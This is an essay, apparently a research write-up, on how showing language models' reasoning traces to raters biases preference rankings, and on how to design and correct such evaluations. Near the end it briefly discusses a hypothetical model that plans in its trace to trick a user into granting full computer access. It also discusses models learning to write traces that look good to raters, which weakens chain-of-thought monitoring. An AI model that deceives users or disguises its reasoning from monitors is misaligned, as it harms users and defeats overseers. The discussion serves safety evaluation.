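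Prolific reports a similar pattern on HUMAINE, where reasoning models gave strong answers but ranked in the bottom half. It attributes this to a "careful and clinical" manner that people find less engaging. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, since it reasons before it answers and topped HUMAINE's earlier ranking. Visible traces might explain part of the low rankings, but the GPT-5 results suggest that reasoning models can lose votes even when no trace is shown.

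### When nothing separates the model from its display

An analyst who knows which outputs had visible traces might try to treat the display as one more style feature. Let *v* be 1 for an output with a visible trace and 0 for one without, and let *δ* be the effect of showing it:

*log-odds that A wins = β*<sub>A</sub> *− β*<sub>B</sub> *+ δ(v*<sub>A</sub> *− v*<sub>B</sub>*)*

If A always shows its trace and B never does, the last bracket is always 1, and the equation becomes

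*log-odds that A wins = (β*<sub>A</sub> *+ δ) − β*<sub>B</sub>

The votes can now reveal only the sum of A's strength and the display effect. Take the invented example again, where A won 45% of votes:

| A's lead on the answers alone | Effect of showing A's trace | Predicted share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.50 | 45% |
| −0.20 | 0 | 45% |
| −0.70 | +0.50 | 45% |

In the first row, A is the better model and showing the trace lowers its rating, while in the last, A is much worse and showing the trace makes up for it. All three rows fit the votes equally well, however many votes there are. Comparing A with other models that never show a trace doesn't help, because the display effect is part of A's measured strength in every comparison.

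Software may still print an answer, because many fitting programs add a small penalty for large coefficients to keep the results stable. With only these two models, and B's strength fixed at zero, the penalty rather than the votes would make such a program split the −0.20 evenly, giving −0.10 to the model and −0.10 to the display.

If showing a trace affects every model's ratings equally, the analyst can still rank the models shown with traces among themselves, and likewise the models shown without them. But the analyst can't tell from the votes where one list stands relative to the other. The assumption of an equal effect is also doubtful, since some traces are much longer and messier than others.

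Prolific could separate the effect of flattery on votes from differences between models because the same model flatters more in some responses than in others. Across all votes, a response that scored one standard deviation higher than its rival for flattery had 1.33 times the odds of winning. Once Prolific accounted for each model's general strength, the figure fell to 1.12, so about 60% of the apparent effect had come from differences between models. This method can't isolate the effect of a trace that is always on the screen, because there are no responses without the trace to compare.

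Loading time on Showdown is an intermediate case. It varies by question, but thinking models are generally slower. Before any adjustment, Claude Opus 4.1 tied with its thinking version. After an adjustment for loading time alone, the thinking version ranked three places lower. Perhaps voters had been giving it undeserved credit for the wait. But slow responses may also have been better in ways Scale AI didn't measure, in which case the adjustment removed credit the thinking version had earned.

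Accidental display failures can provide some of the missing variation. If a parser failed on a tenth of R1's outputs, the analyst could compare R1's ratings with and without a visible trace. But such failures aren't random. Hard questions produce longer traces, which are more likely to hit a length limit, so R1 might score badly on the outputs without traces because the questions were hard. To measure the effect reliably, researchers have to choose randomly which outputs appear with their traces.

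### Length as a substitute

An analyst who doesn't know which outputs had visible traces can control for length, since outputs with traces are usually long. This corrects only part of the error caused by showing traces, and it can make the error worse.

Length control assumes that the extra text in a trace affects voters in the same way as extra text in an answer. Suppose that voters generally like long answers, and that the fitted model puts an advantage of 0.40 on a length gap as large as the one between A and B. In the invented example, A's answers have a true lead of 0.30, but the visible trace reduces it to −0.20. Removing the supposed benefit of length gives

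*−0.20 − 0.40 = −0.60*

The adjusted result is further from the truth than the raw one, because the correction treats A's handicap as an advantage. The same error could explain DeepSeek R1's fall from 13th to 21st on Showdown if voters saw its trace, but the fall could just as well be a fair correction for long answers. On HUMAINE, where length was a slight disadvantage, the same kind of correction would have moved A up, though probably not by much.

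The choice of formula also matters, because traces are much longer than the length differences analysts usually use to estimate *γ*. Suppose A and B both write 300-token answers, and A's output also includes a 4,000-token trace. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's formula gives a length difference of 0.87, which rises only to 0.93 if the trace doubles to 8,000 tokens. In a model that uses the plain difference in tokens, as Scale AI's appears to, doubling the trace doubles the adjustment. Nobody knows which formula better matches how voters react to traces.

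Length control can remove real differences between answers even when no trace is shown. An answer about a tax refund may be long because it shows how the refund was calculated, and people may prefer it for that reason. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang note that their analysis doesn't account for unmeasured factors, such as a chain-of-thought explanation, that could make an answer both longer and better. They meant an explanation inside the answer, but a visible trace raises the same problem. Arena repeated the warning when it later added a control for how positive an answer sounds.

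Style features also affect one another. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reports that asking a model to be concise made it seem less expert to the language models that judged it. People may react differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that an analyst can correct for length without affecting other features. Prolific also found that long responses did well when they were more complete, and that padding didn't help, so a correction that treats all extra words alike will lower some models' scores for being thorough.

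### Repairing ratings already collected

Organizers who suspect that raters saw traces can often learn something from their existing data, starting with the stored text. Searching for only the closing tag will catch outputs whose opening tag is missing. Traces without tags are harder to find, but phrases such as "wait, let me check" and references to "the user" are good clues. A language model can sort the doubtful cases, as Wang and colleagues' inspector did for leaked reasoning.

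The stored data may not show whether raters saw a trace. A saved trace may never have been displayed, and one kept in a separate field may have appeared above every answer. The organizers should therefore load some of the records into the original survey page to check. Outsiders can rarely do any of this. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 conversations, which anyone can search, but Prolific doesn't release HUMAINE's conversations because it doesn't want developers to tune models to them, and Scale AI doesn't share the votes behind its ranking.

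Raters' comments may help where the text doesn't settle the matter. The comments that Prolific quotes include "walls of text", "a thesis every time" and a complaint about a very slow model that sent one word at a time. A long trace or a long answer could provoke any of these. Remarks that a model "talks to itself", "changes its mind" or "talks about me as if I'm not there" would be better evidence of a trace. Whoever sorts the comments shouldn't know which model each one is about, because someone who expects a trace can easily find signs of one. Comments are optional on HUMAINE, and the people who write them may not be typical.

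Prolific tried to explain votes by having a language model look at people's choices and suggest reasons for them, such as that the winning response named its sources. When Prolific scored responses for these features without revealing which had won, adding the scores made its predictions 1.4 percentage points less accurate. A convincing explanation of why raters preferred one output may therefore have little to do with their actual reasons.

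The most informative way to correct the ranking is to collect some new ratings. The organizers take a random sample of A's stored outputs and delete the traces, leaving the answers unchanged. One group of new raters scores these versions, and another scores the same outputs in the original display. New raters may be stricter than the old ones, and without the second group, the organizers could mistake that strictness for an effect of the display.

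The sample needn't be huge. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the difference between two groups with *n* independent ratings each is

*1.96 × √(2 / n)*

which is 0.28 for 100 ratings per group and 0.14 for 400. In the first invented survey, A trailed B by 0.16, and the display effect was −0.36. With 100 ratings per group, the estimate might be −0.36 ± 0.28, which leaves open whether A should be ahead. With 400, it would be −0.36 ± 0.14, enough to put A back in front if the original averages were precise.

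Re-rating works less well for conversations. On HUMAINE, what was on the screen may have influenced a participant's next message, and removing a trace afterward can't change that. New raters also lack the original user's reason for asking. Re-rating only the first reply is safer, but the result is then an estimate for first replies only.

Organizers who can't collect new ratings can still report bounds, meaning the highest and lowest scores that the answers could have earned. Let *m* be the recorded average, *p* the share of ratings that may reflect the trace instead of the answer, and *t* the average of those ratings. Then

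*q = (m − p × t) / (1 − p)*

if the answers behind those ratings are about as good as the others. Nobody knows *t*, but on a five-point scale it must lie between 1 and 5. With A's average of 3.74 and *p* = 0.3, the answers could merit anything from 3.20 to 4.91. B's 3.9 falls well inside that range, so the survey can't say which model is better. If a search of the stored text shows that only 5% of A's outputs had visible traces, the range narrows to 3.67 to 3.88, and B stays ahead whatever raters thought of the traces.

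For pairwise votes, it is simpler to report how large a display effect would have to be to change the order. On Showdown's launch ranking, after style control, Claude Opus 4.1 led its thinking version by 26 points. On the conventional Elo scale, that is a difference of 0.15 in log-odds, or a 54% win rate. If voters saw the thinking, a display penalty less than a third the size of the invented one would account for the whole gap.

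## How should an evaluation present reasoning to raters?

How an evaluation should present reasoning depends on what it is meant to measure. An organizer who wants to know which model gives the best answers should show raters only the final answers. One who wants to know which product people like best should show each product as its users see it, including any visible reasoning. One who wants to evaluate the reasoning itself should show raters the trace, label it separately from the answer, and ask separate questions about it. This advice rests more on the logic of measurement than on experiments, because nobody seems to have measured how much a poor choice of display distorts the results.

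### From the target to the display

Suppose a public library wants a language model to draft email replies to patrons. The patrons will receive only the answer, so raters should see only the answer. If the library instead plans to buy staff subscriptions to a chat app, it is also paying for the app's reasoning panel, formatting and response time. If librarians must check the reasoning before a reply goes out, the evaluation should test whether they can follow it.

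| Target quantity | What raters see | What they are asked |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | Final answers only, all in one format | How good is this answer? |
| Experience of the product | Each product's real interface | How well did this work for you? |
| Quality of the reasoning | The trace in a labeled box | Can you follow it? Are any steps missing? |

Product evaluations are the easiest to get wrong, because text collected through an API can look different from text in the product. On Showdown, Scale AI showed voters whatever the API returned, and some models, including o3 and o4-mini, didn't consistently use Markdown, the codes that produce headings and bold text. Those models tended to rank lower. Showdown's votes come from a working chat app, so they are a fair guide to how much people like the models in that app, but a poorer guide to how much they would like them in ChatGPT,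 where OpenAI controls the formatting.

Pasting a raw trace above each answer would also be unrealistic for most products. Ronacher points out that users rarely see raw traces, and considers their length and confusing style a good reason to keep them apart from normal output. Preambles, however, belong in a product evaluation, because the OpenAI guide quoted in *Errors in chat template compared to spec* describes them as text for the end user, "unlike the chain-of-thought". An evaluation of answers alone can leave preambles out, as long as it does so for every model.

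Showing the real interface weakens the blinding, since many people will recognize a product they use. The organizer can hide the logo, but a familiar layout may still reveal the product. This is tolerable in a product evaluation, because people's opinion of a brand is part of their experience of the product. The organizer should date the published score, since companies change how much reasoning they show.

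An evaluation can use the same raters to score both the answer and the trace. Raters first score the answer without seeing the trace, because they can't judge the answer alone after reading it. They then see the trace and answer separate questions about it, without being able to change their first score.

### When the reasoning is the target

Two studies had people judge traces on purpose, and they made different choices about what to leave on the screen.

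In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to predict how people choose between gambles, such as one that pays $27 for certain and one that pays $25 nine times in ten and $92 otherwise. The model had to explain its reasoning and then estimate what share of people would choose each gamble. The team wanted to know whether training had improved the reasoning as well as the predictions.

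Zhu and colleagues had twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, each judge ten pairs of explanations, one from the original model and one from the trained model. They deleted the final predictions so that the volunteers would judge the reasoning and not the accuracy of the forecast. They labeled the models A and B and randomized which appeared on the left. The volunteers found the trained model's explanation more reasonable in 61.5% of trials, with a 95% margin of roughly 51% to 72%.

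Deleting the prediction was sensible, since a reader who sees an estimate that looks right may give the reasoning credit for it. But the deletion probably didn't hide the prediction completely, because an explanation that dwells on how much people dislike risk gives a strong hint about which gamble the model predicted they would choose.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, asked a narrower question: does the model change its strategy partway through? Six volunteers saw a math problem and the trace, with the think tags still in place. They didn't see the model's name or size, its settings, or whether it had solved the problem. They answered yes or no, and could add how confident they were, where the change began and a one-sentence reason.

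The instructions defined a change precisely. Switching from completing the square to factoring counted, but fixing an arithmetic slip or the word "wait" on its own did not. Doubtful cases counted as "no". Volunteers practiced on examples with immediate feedback, and the team mixed in items with known answers to catch careless work.

Even so, on a set of 20 traces, pairs of volunteers agreed only 70% of the time on average, or 0.42 out of 1 after allowing for chance. Another study of traces, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), reports that agreement for a reasoning model rose from 0.29 to 0.48 under a revised labeling scheme. So an organizer should expect to rewrite the questions at least once. Yes-or-no questions may be the safest start. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeated an earlier evaluation of a tool for finding translation errors, suggests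 that results are easier to reproduce when raters have very few options.

Whether to show the final answer beside the trace depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score traces from 0 to 4 each on legibility (whether the user could follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the model's answer). A rater has to see the answer to judge coverage but can judge legibility from the trace alone.

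These scales are useful partly because a long trace that explores wrong paths can still score 4 for legibility, so a low score means that the reader couldn't follow the trace. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the scoring, R1's traces earned 99% of the available points for legibility. This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Bhambri and colleagues, in which people found raw R1 traces frustrating and difficult to follow. Perhaps long, tedious text affects a language model less than it affects people. The traces also differed, since Emmons and colleagues scored only those that led to correct answers, on much harder problems. An organizer who wants to know whether people can follow a trace should have people rate it.

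Evaluations should avoid asking ordinary raters whether a trace reflects how the model really reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) asks annotators this question, tells them clearly that the task "is not about whether the final answer is correct", and lets them answer "uncertain". But Levy and colleagues' participants did little better than chance at identifying which steps had influenced which, so ordinary raters probably can't answer it. It is more realistic to ask them whether the text is clear and complete.

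### Preparing the outputs

The first step in preparing outputs for raters is to check that every stored output has an answer, that the answer contains none of the reasoning trace, and that no stray tags remain. One person can read a few hundred outputs in full. If there are thousands, a language model can flag the suspicious ones, and a person can read those plus a random sample of the rest.

An empty reasoning field is an easy-to-check warning sign that reasoning may have leaked into the answer. In *GPT-5 sometimes returns intermediate reasoning steps in final `output_text` blocks*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that the reasoning field was empty whenever working text appeared in the answer. An empty field doesn't prove leakage, however. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that 8 of 500 GPT-5.4 calls with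 high reasoning effort returned no trace.

Length is a poor sign that an answer contains reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) had a language model read answers and mark any that contained at least one step toward the result. On a set of questions whose answers are names, a cutoff of 64 tokens would have found only 13% of the marked answers. The definition was broad enough to include ordinary explanations, so most of what the cutoff missed may have been harmless. But an organizer who checks only long answers will also miss short passages of reasoning.

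Next come the rules for outputs that went wrong. The organizer should write them down before seeing any scores, because it is tempting to be lenient with a favorite. When the target is answer quality, these would be reasonable:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Software joined the trace to the answer | Separate them and show the answer |
| The output hit its length limit before the answer | Run it again with a higher limit, the same for every model |
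| There is still no answer | Count it as a failure and report how often it happened |
| The model wrote working text in its answer | Leave it in and report how often it happened |

An evaluation should correct the evaluator's mistakes but not the model's. If a model fills its reply with "wait, let me check", users will have to read that too, so rating a cleaned-up version would give the model a score it doesn't deserve. Organizers who also want to assess the underlying answers can have a cleaned copy rated separately.

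Dropping the outputs without an answer can change the ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A answers 90 of 100 questions and averages 4.2 out of 5 on those. Model B answers all 100 and averages 4.0. If the organizer drops A's blanks, A wins. If each blank scores 1, A's average is

*0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.88*

and B wins. Neither figure is wrong, but they answer different questions, so the report should give both. The blanks are also likely to fall on the hardest questions, which would make 4.2 too generous.

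When a model gives no final answer, an evaluation should not fill in the last conclusion from the trace. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026), which tested reasoning models on questions about images, found an explicit answer in only 34% of traces. In some outputs the final answer contradicted the one in the trace, typically because the model restarted the task after the closing tag and answered from the image. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a trace that stops early what the model would have answered.

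### Preparing the survey

Once the answers are clean, the organizer can display them the same way for every model, with one font, one way of rendering Markdown, and the whole answer shown at once instead of word by word. In a pairwise survey, each model should appear on the left in half of its comparisons.

A comparison of traces should include only models that release them in full. Some companies release only summaries, so showing every model's reasoning doesn't make the display equal. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) labeled how models went about marking flawed homework, using the full trace where one was available and the company's summary where it wasn't. A difference between two models' labels could then come from the summarizing. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) ran into the same limit with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and tried substituting explanations written after the fact,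 which may be useful but aren't traces.

Raters then need to know what to score. For answer quality, the instruction could be: "Score the reply in the box. Don't add or take away points for how you think the model produced it." *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) warns that better guidelines may not be enough, and says that a well-designed interface can improve accuracy by reducing mental effort. If a trace is on the screen, a heading above it will probably help more than instructions that raters read twenty minutes earlier.

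A pilot can test whether the display makes the model's final answer clear. After scoring an output, each participant is asked, "What answer did the model give?" The organizer compares the replies with the stored final answers. If the final answer said to refreeze the chicken and a participant writes that it should go in the trash, the display needs fixing. The question should come after the score because people who expect it will read more carefully.

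Even a tiny pilot can be worthwhile. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), a trial with five people led the researchers to add a group that saw the AI's recommendation without any explanation. But five people are too few to catch an occasional misreading. If 10% of raters mistake part of the trace for the answer, the chance that at least one of *n* pilot participants does so is

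*1 − 0.9*<sup>n</sup>

which is 41% for five people and 96% for thirty.

Before the survey opens, the organizer should take screenshots of it on a computer and on a phone, with both a long output and a short one. Palod and colleagues reproduce the screens their participants saw, in order. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), an experiment in which people checked a model's solutions to math problems, has its screenshots and the model's responses online. Saving the survey software is better, but harder. *With a Little Help from the Authors* reports that, even with good documentation and well-organized code, the original interface couldn't be run without help. It recommends packaging the interface with all the software it depends on.

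The last step is to publish the exact text that raters saw, next to their scores. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French government does this for its public site, where people vote between two anonymous models. The government publishes the conversations, votes and reactions, after removing the roughly 5% of conversations that may contain personal data. Anyone can search the published conversations for leaked reasoning. Lei and colleagues likewise kept each annotator's labels in their study materials, so others can check each disagreement.

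Reporting standards could make it routine to disclose whether raters saw a trace. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposed format for evaluation reports, asks evaluators to state the input conditions, such as whether a model received images and text or text alone. Evaluators could add one sentence saying whether raters saw a trace. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out which models can join its ranking, how often they appear and how many votes they need (at least 1,000), but it has no rule on how voters see reasoning.

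### An experiment that measures the display effect

To measure how much the display affects ratings, an organizer can prepare three versions of the same stored outputs. The first shows only the final answer. The second shows the trace in a box labeled "Working" and the answer in a box labeled "Answer". The third runs the trace and answer together as one text, without tags. A computer assigns each rater to one version at random, and every answer appears equally often in all three, so no group gets easier questions.

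Each pair of groups answers a different question:

*unseparated − answer only = (separated − answer only) + (unseparated − separated)*

The left side is the full display effect of an unseparated trace. The first bracket is the effect of making the reasoning available, and the second is the effect of removing the boundary. Suppose the average ratings are 3.9 for the answer alone, 4.0 with a separated trace and 3.6 with an unseparated one. Making the reasoning available raises the rating by 0.1 and removing the boundary lowers it by 0.4, so the full effect is −0.3. An organizer who had skipped the separated version would see only the full effect and might conclude that people dislike seeing reasoning.

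Everything else has to stay the same across groups. All groups should answer the same questions, unlike in Fernandes and colleagues' study, where only the people who saw reasoning had to rate its usefulness after every problem. The full text should appear at once, or the groups with traces will also wait longer. The labeled box should be open from the start, because raters who never open a closed panel see only the answer. If the real product has a closed panel, the organizer can keep it closed and record who opens it, but should still compare whole groups, because the people who choose to open the panel may be stricter or more curious than the rest.

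A second experiment can test whether the display affects two models differently. This matters for rankings because an equal penalty on both models leaves their order unchanged. The experiment needs four groups of ratings, covering each model with and without its trace. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) is a good example of a four-group design. Its participants tried an AI assistant on the same Reddit page, with the same post and comments. The assistant varied only in whether it had one function or three and whether it displayed a rationale. The study also included questions to check that participants had noticed these differences, and a display experiment should do the same.

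Both experiments need models whose full traces are available, such as R1 or gpt-oss, so the results may not apply to GPT-5 or Claude.

### How many ratings does it take?

The number depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For a comparison of two groups, each needs

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²*

independent ratings, where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual scores and *Δ* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. With *σ* = 1 and *Δ* = 0.3,

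*n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 175*

so the experiment with three displays needs about 525 ratings. That assumes the organizer names one main comparison in advance. Testing all three pairs with a stricter threshold, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, takes about 233 per group.

A study of this size can't prove that the display makes no difference. With 175 ratings per group, the margin of error is about ±0.21. If the measured effect were −0.05, the true effect could be anywhere from −0.26 to +0.16, and a penalty of 0.26 is enough to reverse the ranking of two closely rated models. The organizer should report that range, not just "no significant effect".

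Comparing two models' display effects is more expensive. The quantity of interest is

*(A with trace − A without) − (B with trace − B without)*

and it combines the noise from four averages instead of two. To detect a difference of 0.3 between the two effects, each of the four cells needs

*n = 4 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 350*

ratings, or about 1,400 in total. This would cover a case where showing the trace costs A 0.3 points and costs B nothing. If it costs B 0.15, the difference between the effects is only 0.15, and each cell needs about 1,400 ratings.

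These figures count independent ratings, and forty scores from one person aren't independent. A strict rater is strict forty times. If each person gives *m* ratings under a single display, the organizer should multiply the required number by

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

where *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings from the same person. For *ρ* = 0.2, the requirement of 175 becomes:

| Ratings per person | Ratings per group | People per group |
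|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 175 |
| 5 | 315 | 63 |
| 10 | 490 | 49 |
| 40 | 1,540 | 39 |

Going from ten ratings per person to forty triples the total work and reduces each group by only ten people. It also tires the raters, which could change how they respond to a long trace.

The value of *ρ* varies between surveys, and a pilot with several ratings per person gives a first estimate. Zhu and colleagues' results give another. Their 200 judgments would have a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points if they were independent, but they report 5.2. The squared ratio of the two is about 2.3, which implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.14 with ten judgments per person, though twenty people are too few for a precise estimate. The correction matters less where people vote only a few times, as on Showdown, where about 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer.

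An evaluation needs fewer ratings if each person rates some outputs in every display. A strict rater then lowers all the averages equally, so the strictness cancels out when the displays are compared. With *ρ* = 0.2 and the same display effect for everyone, about 140 ratings per display would be enough. However, raters can see what is changing. Someone who has just read five answers without traces may judge the next one, with its trace attached, more harshly than someone who has seen only answers with traces. That contrast is worth including to reproduce a survey that mixed the two displays. Otherwise, one display per person is safer.

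### Objections to hiding the trace

Showing raters only the answer departs from real use on DeepSeek's website, where people see R1's reasoning. That is a good reason to evaluate the product in its real interface, but not to add the trace to a survey about answers. Adding it wouldn't make the survey realistic, because website users can ignore the reasoning or read it while they wait, and someone scoring a single block of text in a spreadsheet can't do either.

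A more serious worry is that hiding traces keeps safety information from raters. Emmons and colleagues give the example of a model that plans to trick a user into granting full access to a computer. The plan might appear in the trace but not in the model's friendly answer. Raters who saw only the answer would give this model a good score.

An evaluation should keep every trace and have someone review it for safety. An overall quality score is a poor way to catch a dangerous plan, because a rater who notices one can only take off a few points, and averaging hides the deduction. Judging safety from a trace is hard even for people who are looking for danger. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), annotators read traces and predicted whether the final response would be safe. Those who had studied labeled examples were right 76% of the time, with agreement of only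 0.29. They described the work as tiring and said the traces rarely made the outcome clear, since a model could call a request harmful in its trace and still give an unsafe answer. Traces can still help with safety review, because spotting a bad intention is a different task from predicting an answer, and a reviewer who has both texts doesn't need to predict anything. But the result suggests that ordinary survey raters, reading quickly and thinking about quality, would miss a lot.

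Showing traces to raters could make the traces less useful for safety. If a developer trains a model on the ratings, and raters mark down traces that look bad, the model may learn to write traces that look good. Emmons and colleagues warn that changes to training rewards could make reasoning harder to monitor, and OpenAI avoided directly optimizing gpt-oss traces for a similar reason. The risk is smaller for a survey that only ranks finished models, unless someone later uses the data for training.

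The strongest objection to showing only answers is that it favors models that write polished ones. Suppose two models correctly answer that a tenant must give notice by March 31. One gives only the date and leaves its reasons in the trace, while the other adds two sentences of explanation. Raters will probably prefer the second answer. That is fair if users will also see only the answer, because the second one is better for them.

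Rating replies without the trace is less fair when a polished answer is wrong. In Palod and colleagues' study, people without the trace accepted fewer of the right answers and about as many of the wrong ones, so raters who can't judge a subject themselves may be less accurate without it. But showing traces would help them check only the models that release one, which would replace one bias with another. Expert raters, or a reference answer beside each reply, would help with every model equally. The organizer can also score correctness separately from clarity, so that good writing can't make up for a factual error.

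An answer-only display also shows raters more working from some models than from others. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* reports that, on a spelling task, two Claude models with reasoning switched off spelled the word out in 100% and 87% of their visible replies. Deleting this working to make the comparison look even would be a mistake, because people who use those models see it too and can use it to check the result.
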